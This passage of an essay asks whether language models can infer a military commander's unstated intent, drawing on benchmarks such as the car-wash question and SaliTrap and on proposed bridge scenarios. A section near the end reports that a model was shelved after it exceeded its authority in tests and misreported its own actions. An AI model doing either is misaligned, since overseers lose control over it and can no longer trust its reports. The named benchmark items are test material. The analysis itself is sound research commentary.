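Oka cautiously concludes that a few models may be acquiring capacities sufficient for meaningful and stable answers to both problems. The large models clearly outscored the small ones, and the more capable models available now would presumably do better still. But the scores are weak evidence of smaller differences between models. GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own, and no person checked its marking. Oka writes that Phi 3 and a compressed version of it gave answers with superficially identical content, yet one scored 28 and the other 19, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4o and Claude. Nobody gave people the same questions, so there is no human score for comparison, and there is no map of the city to show which route is right.

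The kluben task has little to do with grounding, because nobody has ever touched a kluben and a fluent writer can make up a story about one whether or not the words connect to anything in the world.

The city task tests relevance, but only after somebody has listed ten candidates and asked which ones matter. Arkin's simulated convoy mission gave the governor the same kind of help. Dennett's R2D1 could pass this test, because it was correctly sorting facts into relevant and irrelevant when the bomb went off. A unit that describes the right choice when asked has shown that it has the necessary knowledge. To make that choice at the bridge, it also has to use the knowledge without being asked, when the report about the transporter is one of a hundred. Models can fail to do this even when they have the knowledge.

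### What the best workers do

Better evidence that a model can pick up unwritten know-how, and that the know-how then works, comes from a company's help desk. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered questions about a large firm's business software by text chat. The firm gave them an assistant built on a language model that was further trained on the firm's own support conversations, along with data on how each one turned out and whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Because agents got the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not have it yet.

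Agents using the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced resolved about 30% more. The most skilled and most experienced worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

Two details suggest that the assistant was passing on what the best agents did. Weaker agents' messages became more like those of stronger agents. Agents who had used the assistant for a while also kept some of their improvement during software outages, when it gave them no suggestions, so they had apparently learned something themselves. Unlike the officers the army interviewed, the best agents did not have to explain their skill.

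The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom met but which appeared often enough in the firm's records for the model to learn from. This supports the reply to the fifth premise, since a machine that has learned from a whole army's experience could help a lieutenant with a problem new to her, but it offers much less for a situation that is new to everyone.

A help desk is also close to an ideal setting for this. The firm had millions of conversations about the same products, it learned within minutes whether an answer had worked, and customers were not trying to mislead the model. A human agent decided what to send. The study measured solved problems, so it does not directly show whether the model inferred what a customer wanted or matched a question to an old answer.

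### General and local background

A subordinate needs roughly two kinds of knowledge to fill in what an order leaves out. *General background* holds across many orders and armies. For example, heavy vehicles need strong bridges, brigades run late, and frightened people at night may not understand a shouted warning. Most of this appears in text, sometimes in field manuals. *Local background* applies to one time, place and set of people, and public text does not contain it. It includes facts such as that this commander pads her timings by an hour, that the division is staging a feint ten miles south, and that the ford closed after the model's training ended.

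A language model's training reaches the cultural layer of Pigeau and McCann's pyramid and much of the military layer, but very little of the personal layer at the top. People tend to expect the reverse, that a machine would learn the top layer and miss the ones Pigeau and McCann considered deepest.

The commander can supply some local background in the *prompt*, the text the model receives when it is used. A hundred reports of 40 words each come to 4,000 words, which any current model can take in at once. The prompt can also include the brigade's order, its movement table and the division's intent. The commander need not even mention her habit of padding if the model also gets twenty of her past orders with the units' actual arrival times.

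A longer record is harder to supply. If the brigade sends 300 messages a day, a year of them is over four million words, more than most models accept at once. A person or program must then choose which messages to include, so the relevance problem remains. Military Strategy Magazine reports that US Army War College experiments with staff officers found that language models lacked reliable memory beyond what fits in the prompt and had no real ability to reason about geography. A unit would need that ability to see that the flooded ford leaves the brigade no other way across.

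Some local background never reaches a prompt because nobody wrote it down. In 1999 several people at the CIA knew where the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was, but their knowledge did not prevent its bombing. Other background is left out because it is secret. A commander may not want the division's feint described in the memory of a vehicle that the enemy could capture. She might keep it from a lieutenant for the same reason, and then neither the vehicle nor the lieutenant can interpret the silent radio.

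Shattuck's results suggest that this gap may matter less than commanders suppose, since officers who had served longer under the same battalion commander did not do visibly better. Either knowing the commander adds little that officers need to interpret an order, or they have that knowledge and don't use it. The study included too few officers to tell which, but in either case a newly arrived machine would not start far behind.

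A model with good general background but missing local background tends to apply the usual assumptions where they don't hold. For example, nearly every text about a crossing treats the bridge as something to preserve. If a commander intends to sacrifice the bridge once the lead battalion is over, and nobody has told the model, it will consistently protect the bridge, whereas someone who knew nothing about warfare might at least have hesitated.

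### Few battles, many secrets and an enemy

Many writers on military affairs doubt that data can do for armies what it has done for companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) warn that machine predictions are unreliable when no data exist about a situation, and worse than useless when an enemy has tampered with the data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) also points to legal limits on data collection, barriers between classified systems, and spoofing by the enemy's own AI. He expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts, but not to end strategic surprise.

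The shortage of combat data is a serious obstacle for a system that must learn to win battles from records of past ones. It matters less for understanding what an order leaves unstated. A model can learn that burning wrecks block a bridge from accident reports and ordinary news stories, without records of river crossings under fire. An army can partly overcome the problem of secrecy by running a model on its own closed network and giving it classified orders there, but the model will still not know about a feint that the commander prefers not to write down.

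The enemy poses a harder problem, which more data will not solve. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if AI becomes good at predicting the solution to a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The enemy can also attack local background information before it reaches the machine. In 2009, militia fighters in Iraq used off-the-shelf software to intercept unencrypted video from American Predator drones, and an enemy who can read a unit's reports may learn to forge them. People fall for forged reports too, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, unlike lieutenants, whose instincts differ. The enemy can buy or steal a copy and test it until he finds a deception that works.

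### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay's main objection, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), would hold even if data were plentiful. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. *Prediction* means using available information to fill in what is missing, as when software recognises a tank or estimates when a column will arrive. *Judgment* means deciding how much things are worth. Machine learning has lowered the price of prediction, and when the price of one good falls, the goods used with it become more valuable, as butter does when bread gets cheaper. They conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

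Their earlier essay sorts military work by how good the data are and how easily someone can say beforehand what matters.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals easy to define** | Machines can do the work: logistics, administration | Machines are risky: targeting errors |
| **Goals hard to define** | People work with machines: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

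The commander made the main judgment when she gave the bridge order, although the case looks like one for the bottom right-hand corner. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that the consummate act of judgment in war is setting the objectives and the limits, and her order did that. The unit has to work out how her priorities apply to a case she did not mention. Her answer is missing information, and estimating it from her order, her past orders and what commanders generally want is a prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. Shattuck's experiment scored company commanders on this kind of prediction.

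A Georgia Tech summary of the same work defines judgment more broadly, as determining the best way to act in line with one's goals and values. By that definition, the unit at the bridge exercises judgment all night. This matters because Goldfarb and Lindsay think judgment can pass to a machine only if somebody can state it in advance. Their example is medicine, where some diagnoses lead to a standard treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies so much between patients that a doctor must decide each time. However, a learned model can estimate a person's likely choice from examples, as the help-desk assistant did, without anyone stating the judgment in advance.

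The objection does hold when the commander has no answer to predict. If the refugees are halfway across as the brigade arrives, and enemy gunners are finding the range, she may never have decided how many of her soldiers' lives she would risk to let the families finish crossing. Predicting what she would say then means guessing at a decision she has not made. A lieutenant in that position makes the decision herself and is accountable for it.

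### Induction and abduction

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, who work on strategy and nuclear politics, argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that command decisions in war require abductive logic, while machine learning relies on inductive logic. They think neither can replace the other, so more data or computing power would make no difference.

Induction generalises from past cases. If most brigades that lost a transporter on the road arrived late, a brigade that has just lost one will probably be late too. Abduction starts with a puzzling fact and looks for an explanation. If a brigade's radio and guns have both gone quiet, the division may be hiding its approach, which would explain both silences. Counting past radio silences cannot produce that explanation, because the count does not identify which other facts to consider alongside the radio.

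Training a language model is a kind of induction, since it fits the model to regularities in existing text, but the trained model need not generalise only as a table of past cases would. Those regularities include patterns in how people explain things. Detective stories, medical case reports, accident inquiries and histories of lost battles all describe puzzling facts and then explain them, and a model that predicts such texts well must favour good explanations over bad ones. If asked why a friendly column might fall silent at four in the morning, a current model will readily suggest radio discipline, ambush, jamming and a dead battery. Hunter and Bowen discuss programs that play chess and Go, which can't do this, and say in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction.

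In *Fighting with Data* (2026), C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College takes nearly the opposite view, that AI-enabled systems are particularly valuable for abductive reasoning. In his example, a pattern-recognition model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley that are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation is a feint, or that it protects something valuable such as air defences. They then have the model search for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit either idea, and the model revises its assessment as reports come in.

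In Pfaff's made-up example, people have the ideas, while the model flags the oddity and weighs the evidence. This fits a weaker version of Hunter and Bowen's claim, that machines help most with the parts of abduction that come before and after the guess. Pfaff also explains why the stronger version is hard to test in the field. Someone can check whether a classifier was right about a tank, but an assessment of what the enemy intends may remain disputable even afterwards, and a failed plan may have been the best one available. A commander's intent is easier to test in this respect because the commander can say what she wanted.

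Hunter and Bowen have a stronger argument about which explanation a model will choose. A model trained on typical cases will lean towards the typical explanation, and a competent enemy arranges things so that the typical explanation is wrong. This is a reason to expect errors in the cases that matter most, but it does not prove there is a limit that more data or better training could never overcome.

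### Boyd and Clausewitz

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on two older writers. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist, described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that Boyd cared most about *orientation*, the picture of the world a person uses to interpret what he observes, though most readers have taken Boyd to mean that the faster side wins. Boyd said that genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences and unfolding circumstances all shape orientation. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, used "genius" for what a commander relies on when the rules no longer help. Johnson thinks that officers need both orientation and genius to act on a senior commander's intent, and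 that algorithms that are "static, pre-defined, and isolated" can have neither.

A language model absorbs more of cultural traditions than of anything else on Boyd's list. It also absorbs a great deal of other people's experience, and the prompt can supply unfolding circumstances. Clausewitz argued that no theory could serve as a scaffold for the commander, because genius works outside the rules. This counts against a governor with the laws of war written into it, but much less against a model whose behaviour nobody wrote as rules.

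In a note, Johnson limits his argument to narrow, task-specific systems, such as face recognition, navigation and digital assistants like Siri. The article came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. A system that reads the division's intent, the weather and the night's reports together is much less isolated than the ones he had in mind.

"Static" is a better criticism. In Boyd's account, acting changes a person's orientation, which changes what he notices next. The weights of most language models stay fixed during use, so whatever a unit learns between midnight and 0500 exists only as text in its prompt. A lieutenant who spends those hours on the bridge hears the traffic thin out, sees the refugees' mood change, and adjusts without writing anything down. The unit has only its log, and if nobody thought to make it record how the crowd was behaving, then by 0500 it has no information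 about this crowd to reason from, however much it absorbed about crowds in training.

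## When a model has the knowledge but does not use it

Even if the uncrewed unit at the bridge runs on a language model that has learned a lot about rivers, columns and engineers, it could mishandle the order in three ways.

- It may lack a fact. Nobody told the model that the ford has closed, so it assumes that the brigade can cross there.
- It may have a fact and not bring it to bear. The model would tell you that a brigade cannot cross a collapsed bridge, but when its order is to keep the enemy off until 0600, it plans to shell the tanks on the span.
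- It may notice a fact and act against it. Its log says "brigade still crossing", and it leaves at 0600 because that is the time in the order.

More data, in training or in the prompt, helps with the first failure. More facts do little about the other two, because the model already has the fact that matters. Training that rewards the model for using what it knows might help, but testing its knowledge would not show whether that training had worked.

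The reply to the fifth premise is that learned models absorb the missing background. This mostly addresses the first failure. Researchers have begun to measure the other two failures, so far mainly with everyday questions.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

In February 2026 a man posting as Kévin on Mastodon, a social network, told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. All four must have had that fact, since any of them could have explained how a car wash works.

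The AI company Opper then put the question to 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time. Its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* also reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people on a polling platform correctly chose to drive, a better result than 48 of the models achieved. Some of the people who got it wrong may have clicked without reading carefully, and some orders are misread for the same reason.

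### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must come too, or because it favours driving in general. Changing the errand can separate these explanations. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk, so if the model still answers "drive", its first answer was not based on the need to bring the car.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 pairs of questions in this way. An unstated requirement decides the answer to one question in each pair, and the other question changes a word or two to remove the requirement and reverse the answer. Human raters chose the more demanding option (such as driving) 96% of the time when the requirement applied and 10% of the time when it did not. The same raters helped to select the questions, so these figures somewhat overstate how well people do.

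| | Chose the demanding option when it was needed | Chose it when it was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks fourth of the ten models over both kinds of question, but it would rank first on a test that used only the first kind. All ten models applied requirements that were absent more often than they missed ones that were present. The exception was the car-wash type of requirement, where an object has to be at the destination. When the errand was to have new tyres fitted across the street, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

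Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 km for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, the distance would make no difference. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car shifted the answer towards driving by a roughly fixed amount. Six of the models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 km. The seventh said "drive" at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away.

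The experiment on the bridge order would need the same kind of pair. A unit that stays past 0600 when the brigade is late has done well, but a unit that always stays until recalled would do the same, and it would also stay on the night the brigade crosses at the ford. Shattuck's lucky matches, where an officer reached the expected decision by misreading his information, had the same ambiguity.

### Problems hidden among numbers

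A larger study came out in July 2026. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests for help with tasks that cannot work as described, and called the collection SaliTrap. Each request surrounds the impossibility with prices, distances and times, six numbers on average, which invite a calculation. There are four kinds of trap:

- *Missing prerequisite* (195 items). The tool lacks something the job needs. A worker has to carry 300 kg of sand in a funnel that is open at the bottom, and the user wants to know how many trips it will take.
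- *Environmental mismatch* (164 items). The surroundings stop the tool from working. An expedition in a powerful magnetic field asks for the cheapest way to navigate and lists the price of compasses.
- *Temporal or physiological violation* (301 items). The plan runs backwards in time or asks the impossible of a human body. A student will start studying the day after tomorrow to improve the mark in an exam from the day before yesterday.
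- *Rule mismatch* (485 items). Something that resembles the real thing stands in for it. A shopper means to pay a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park, and asks how much change to expect.

A model avoids the trap if it identifies the impossibility and declines to plan around it. Another language model sorted the answers.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed it early but went ahead | Missed it, or noticed late |
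|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 21.8% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |
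| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1% | 27.8% | 59.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 59.0% |

The best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the twelve avoided it in under 30%. The last column apparently includes answers that raise the problem late, although the paper defines it as answers that never raise it. The three columns already add up to about 100% for eleven of the models, which leaves no room for late answers elsewhere. Missing prerequisites, the kind of trap closest to the car wash example, were the hardest. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 30% of them, compared with 63% of the rule mismatches.

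Models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more numbers, and more often noticed it only after starting on the sums. This held within each of the four kinds, and most strongly for missing prerequisites. Wu and colleagues compared different requests rather than adding numbers to the same one, so other differences between long and short requests may explain some of the effect. The result is still worrying for military orders, which consist largely of times, distances and quantities.

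These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues say they designed the set to expose weaknesses. They tried each draft on four strong models and kept the drafts that made them fail. If a model spotted the trap easily, a program rewrote the request to hide it better. All four models are also in the table, so the selection worked against them in particular, though two of them still finished first and second. The researchers did not test people on the requests, so nobody knows what a tired human adviser would score. The 71.5% that people scored on the much simpler car-wash question suggests the result would be well short of perfect.

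### Noticing the problem and going ahead

GLM-5.1 noticed the trap early 71% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 68% of the time (the sums of the table's first two columns), so the two would score about the same on a test of knowledge. But Claude declined the task twice as often, because GLM-5.1 usually pointed out the problem and then did the sums anyway.

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time once it had recognised a trap. This figure exaggerates the problem because it leaves out the answers in which the model recognised the trap and declined. If you include those answers and count only early recognition, GLM-5.1 still complied more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (62% of the time versus 20%).

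How much "going ahead" matters depends on whether the model is advising or acting. A model's answer may point out that a funnel will not hold sand, then calculate that moving 300 kg in 8 kg loads would take 38 trips. That fails the test, but it still warns the user, and most people would forgive an adviser for it. A unit at the bridge also acts. If it records that the brigade is still crossing and then drives off, the log entry does not help anyone on the bridge.

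The researchers then checked whether the models had the knowledge. They took every case in which one of four models had noticed the trap but gone ahead anyway, and asked again in three ways. When told that the request contained an impossible premise, the models declined at least 90% of the time. When asked only about the underlying fact, such as whether a funnel can hold sand, they answered correctly at least 90% of the time. A softer hint that something might be impossible worked nearly as well for three of the models but changed only 60% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers.

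Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the model has. This is almost bound to be true of the cases they tested, because the model had already mentioned the problem in its first answer. Their result is little evidence about answers that never mentioned the problem, where the model might have lacked the knowledge.

Their prompting experiment is better evidence on those cases. They added a short instruction to the start of every request, telling the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions could do the job, and to stop if they could not. GLM-5.1 then avoided 57% of the traps, up from 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 43%, up from 13%. The share of answers that missed the trap altogether fell from 27% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43% to 5% for DeepSeek. So both models had the knowledge in nearly all the cases they had missed.

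But in most of the remaining answers, about 42% for GLM-5.1 and 53% for DeepSeek, the model noticed the problem and still did not simply decline. Before the instruction, the shares were 47% and 44%. The explicit instruction not to continue nearly eliminated the second failure but had little effect on the third.

Models may carry out a request without using what they know because their developers trained them on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that do what they asked. If so, training on more text would not change this behavior, but different ratings might.

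### Whether a reminder is enough

The commander might be able to remedy the second failure simply by adding one standing line to every order, telling the unit to check that its action still serves the purpose. SaliTrap cannot show whether this reminder would also make a model find fault with workable requests, because every request in the test is impossible.

Li and colleagues could detect this because they used paired questions. They tried three general reminders on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold, and break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. One of the twelve combinations gave a reliable improvement, of about four points. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 no better at spotting real requirements and about five points more likely to act on absent ones. A unit with that habit might refuse to let friendly engineers onto the bridge because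 of a requirement that did not apply.

Stating the particular requirement did help the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout gained 16 points from clauses like one saying that a couch is too heavy to carry, while models that rarely missed the requirement gained little. But stating the requirement is the same as adding another exception to the order, which somebody has to think of first.

Reminders also seem to work less well in a long prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a short set of reasoning instructions on the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instructions alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the same instructions were placed inside the much longer prompts that a working product uses, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another. The result covers only one model and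 one question, but it could matter for a military system, whose prompt would certainly be long. It would include the rules of engagement, the brigade's order and the night's reports as well as the reminder.

### Losing track of what an action changes

In the car-wash question the model has to supply the missing fact, but models can also fail to use facts they are given. In *ProRAC* (November 2025), Wu and Liu gave three models descriptions of small artificial worlds, such as a depot with trucks, hoists and crates, along with rules for what each action requires and changes. The models then read a list of actions and answered questions about the result.

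GPT-4o answered 89% to 97% of questions correctly when the stories involved blocks on a table and at most five actions. In a harder set of stories about a depot, with up to 19 actions, it answered 74% of the questions about the final state correctly. When Wu and Liu had it work through each story one action at a time, writing out the state of every object after each step, its score rose to 95%. But the same method made the smaller GPT-4o mini worse at the depot questions, and it made GPT-4o worse in a world with a long list of connected places.

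They sorted the mistakes into types and matched them with three old problems in artificial intelligence:

- Sometimes an object that the action had nothing to do with changed its state, or one that should have changed did not. They connect this with the frame problem.
- Sometimes the model missed an indirect effect. It knew that a block moved to the table was now on the table, but not that the block underneath was now clear. Logicians call this the *ramification problem*. At the bridge, the equivalent would be recording that engineers had towed a wreck away without recording that the ramp was open again.
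- Sometimes the model ignored a condition for an action or invented an extra one. They connect this with the qualification problem.

The models' errors only loosely match the qualification and frame problems. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action depends on, but here the researchers had listed them and the models still went wrong. Likewise, a program built on Reiter's solution to the logical frame problem would never conclude that driving a truck repaints a crate. The models made mistakes that such programs do not make, in the kind of tidy world where those programs work best. The mistakes are a sign of the second failure, having the knowledge but not using it, because the facts were in the prompt.

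Wu and Liu do not say how common each type of mistake was. They found wrong answers in one benchmark's answer key and corrected those they could identify. All the test worlds are highly simplified. The models are old, and newer ones would probably keep better track of a depot. The finding that writing down the state after each step helps a capable model is the most likely to last, because the unit at the bridge could do the same in its log.

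### Plausibility

People constantly use background knowledge to decide what a sentence means, usually without noticing. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, April 2026) tested this with 40 ambiguous Turkish sentences. One says that the bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong. Grammatically, either of them could have run away, but fashion models are more likely than bodyguards to flee reporters. Background knowledge favoured the person in the bodyguard's position in half of the sentences and the person in the model's position in the other half.

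Karakaş recruited 102 native speakers and dropped 16 whose responses were unusually fast or slow. The remaining 86 chose the bodyguard's position 65% of the time when plausibility favoured it and 26% of the time when it did not, a shift of 39 points. Karakaş also tested three language models by comparing the probabilities they gave to two continuations, one for each reading. A small Turkish model chose the bodyguard's position 30% of the time in both cases. A second small model shifted by 10 points, which could be due to chance. Qwen3, the largest, shifted by 20 points in the wrong direction, but that result is based on only 20 sentences.

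The study tested only three models, far too few to support its subtitle's claim that humans succeed and large language models do not. Karakaş acknowledges that none was among the strongest available. The people also answered a question, whereas the models only had their probabilities compared. The study also cannot separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. Nobody asked the language models directly whether bodyguards or fashion models run from reporters, so they may have lacked that knowledge. The study does show how readily people let a small difference in plausibility settle what they have read. Orders are full of such ambiguities. "Hold the bridge until the column is across" could refer to two columns, and a lieutenant will usually pick the right one without realising that there was a choice.

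### Newer models

No results on SaliTrap or the paired questions appear to be public for any model released since July 2026. Scores were rising before then. Claude 4.6, from February, avoided 44.5% of the traps and Claude 4.7, from April, avoided 54.8%, while GPT-5.5 did about four points better than GPT-5.4. Generally stronger models also did better on the test, so the newest ones probably improve on these figures.

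The original question has since become a poor test. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive" in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* and explained that the car has to be there. But that was a single answer, and by then the question was famous enough that a model could have read the solution. Tests of situations a model has not met before generally have this problem, since an example stops being new once it is published.

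### The deadline in the order

The bridge order contains one number, the 0600 deadline, and one purpose. If the results on everyday questions carry over, the deadline will strongly influence the model's answer and the purpose will shift it only a little. The model may know that a destroyed bridge is useless to the brigade. But if its plan is about keeping the enemy off the bridge until 0600, it could choose to demolish the span because that is a very reliable way to do so. This would be the second failure, and questioning the model about bridges beforehand would not have warned the commander.

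Nobody has run this test, but there is reason to expect models to do better on it than on the car-wash question, because the order states its purpose while the car-wash question leaves the requirement unstated. A current model given only the order and one question about it would very likely keep the bridge standing. The risk is greater at the end of a long night, when the order is a few lines in a prompt that also contains a hundred reports.

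People, including some of Shattuck's company commanders, fail in the same ways, so the comparison has to be between how often people and models fail. An army also has to consider how alike the failures are. Twelve lieutenants given the same order will make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues found 207 requests, out of 1,145, on which all twelve of their models failed, although there were likely to be many of these because the requests were chosen for defeating models.

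### Overstepping the task

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authority, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model also sometimes inaccurately described what it had and had not done.

The published accounts do not settle whether this was a failure to grasp intent. The model may have misjudged how much freedom its users meant to give it, which would be a failure to grasp implicit intent, since that limits what a subordinate may do. Or it may have recognized the limit and exceeded it to finish the job, much as GLM-5.1 noticed the trap and went ahead in 44% of the SaliTrap requests. In that case it understood the intent, in the sense that it could have told you what the user wanted, but it lacked what Pigeau and McCann call commitment. Inaccurate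 reports about its own actions might suggest that the model was concealing something, but they could also come from poor record-keeping.

One could test whether the model had the knowledge by asking it, with the task removed, whether the user would have wanted it to take that step. Wu and colleagues did this with the bare facts behind their traps. If the model answers no, it had the knowledge, and more examples of what users want would not address the problem.

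In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says that developers must find the line between "staying within scope" and avoiding laziness when a task meets obstacles. Armies face the same trade-off under mission command. Where the line falls depends on the commander, the task and the circumstances, and usually nobody writes it down. So a model that puts the line in the wrong place may have failed to grasp part of the commander's intent, even if it understood the purpose of the task perfectly.

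A model that knows the limit and crosses it is not evidence for the fifth premise, which is about how much a machine learns. It does support the argument's conclusion, because a commander cannot rely on such a model whatever it has learned. The model would also be unreliable in familiar situations, including ones that her order covered in detail.

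## Unfamiliar battlefield situations that would settle the question

Questions about car washes and leaking funnels can show whether a model uses what it knows, but they don't put it on a battlefield or compare it with officers given the same order. A test that does both needs situations that neither the order nor the training data covered. If learned models absorb the missing context, a model in these situations should still do roughly what its commander wanted about as often as a trained officer does. If the argument against machines is right, the model will do well in familiar situations and fail in these.

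### Rare and unfamiliar

A situation can be rare without being unfamiliar. Snow in May would be rare at the bridge, but many people have written about snow on roads, and the usual conclusion, that the brigade will be late, is correct. Pink enemy tanks would be unheard of, but the unit should still keep them off the bridge.

A situation is unfamiliar in the relevant sense when the response that worked in the most similar known cases would defeat the commander's purpose, and neither the order nor the training data explains why. Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, makes the related point that by the time human subordinates need the commander's intent statement, the circumstances in which she wrote it have changed.

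A good test case combines familiar things in a way that nobody has written about. If the right answer depends on a feint that nobody mentioned, the lieutenant and the machine will both miss it, and the test will show only that they lacked a fact.

### The brigade crosses somewhere else

Suppose the brigade switches its crossing to a ford five kilometres upstream at 0200, and the staff forget to tell the unit at the bridge. The unit receives three routine messages instead. Soldiers at a traffic post ask for more lamps at the ford, the crew of a recovery vehicle that was due at the bridge report a new position near the ford, and the brigade's fuel truck drivers ask which track leads down to the water.

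A machine that follows the order literally holds the bridge until 0600 and then leaves, perhaps losing vehicles to defend a road that nobody will use. A good officer would work out what had happened, try to confirm it, and consider whether she was now needed at the ford. She would not leave at once, because part of the brigade might still come her way. A current language model would very likely reach the same conclusion if asked what the three messages meant, but it might not do so unasked.

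Like the car-wash questions, this case needs to be paired with one that has a different answer. In the second case, the same messages arrive, along with a note that the fuel trucks and their recovery vehicle are taking the ford because they are too heavy for the bridge. Everyone else still needs the bridge. A unit that prepares to move in the first case and stays put in the second has kept track of the purpose. If it does the same thing in both, it has acted according to the time or out of habit, which counts against the claim that it has absorbed the context.

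People can fail badly at this. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, went on fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, more than 28 years after his country surrendered. He took the leaflets and newspapers that announced the peace for enemy tricks, and he gave up only when his former commander came to the island and released him from his orders. Onoda was an extreme case, but his mistake was understandable, because enemies do forge such messages. They could easily trick an officer into giving up if he believed every report that his mission was over.

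### Surrendering to a drone

For most of military history, a soldier who walked towards an enemy weapon was attacking it, unless he raised his hands or showed a white flag to the person behind it. Drones changed this. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, signalled their surrender to a small unarmed American drone, because they had learned that naval gunfire followed it. In May 2023 a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, used gestures to plead with a Ukrainian drone attacking his trench near Bakhmut. The Wall Street Journal reported that the operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and that it led him to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots after one robot blew up at their position and another approached. The soldiers held up a cardboard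 sign saying they wanted to give up.

The last of these accounts comes from the brigade itself, which had an interest in the story. In every case, people watching through the machine's camera recognised what they saw, so the cases show that the sign has changed its meaning, but not whether a machine could read it. The Ukrainian operators at Bakhmut had set out to clear a trench and changed their minds about how to do it when the man in it stopped fighting. An order leaves that kind of decision to whoever receives it.

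The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, if he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The law does not list the signs that count as clear, so whoever is holding the weapon has to judge.

Surrender to a drone would have been a good test for a model trained in 2021, but is a poor one now because videos and articles about it are everywhere. The bridge scenario needs a signal that no army has used. Suppose that at 0330 five enemy soldiers come out of the trees, lay their rifles in a row across the road, walk ten paces past them and sit down with their backs to the unit. In the twin scenario, they lay the rifles in the same row but lie down behind them, facing the unit.

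A unit following a literal rule against letting the enemy near the bridge would fire in both cases. Adding a rule to protect people who raise their hands or show a white flag would change nothing, since neither signal appears. A detector trained to find soldiers would correctly report five enemy soldiers on the approach road, and that report could get them killed. A trained officer would almost certainly hold her fire on the seated men, keep them at a distance, watch the trees behind them, and report. A model that had learned why people surrender, and what they do to look harmless, should do the same. Firing at the seated men would weaken the claim that the model has absorbed this context, and treating the men lying behind their rifles as prisoners would weaken it just as much.

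### Somersaults, a cardboard box and tyres

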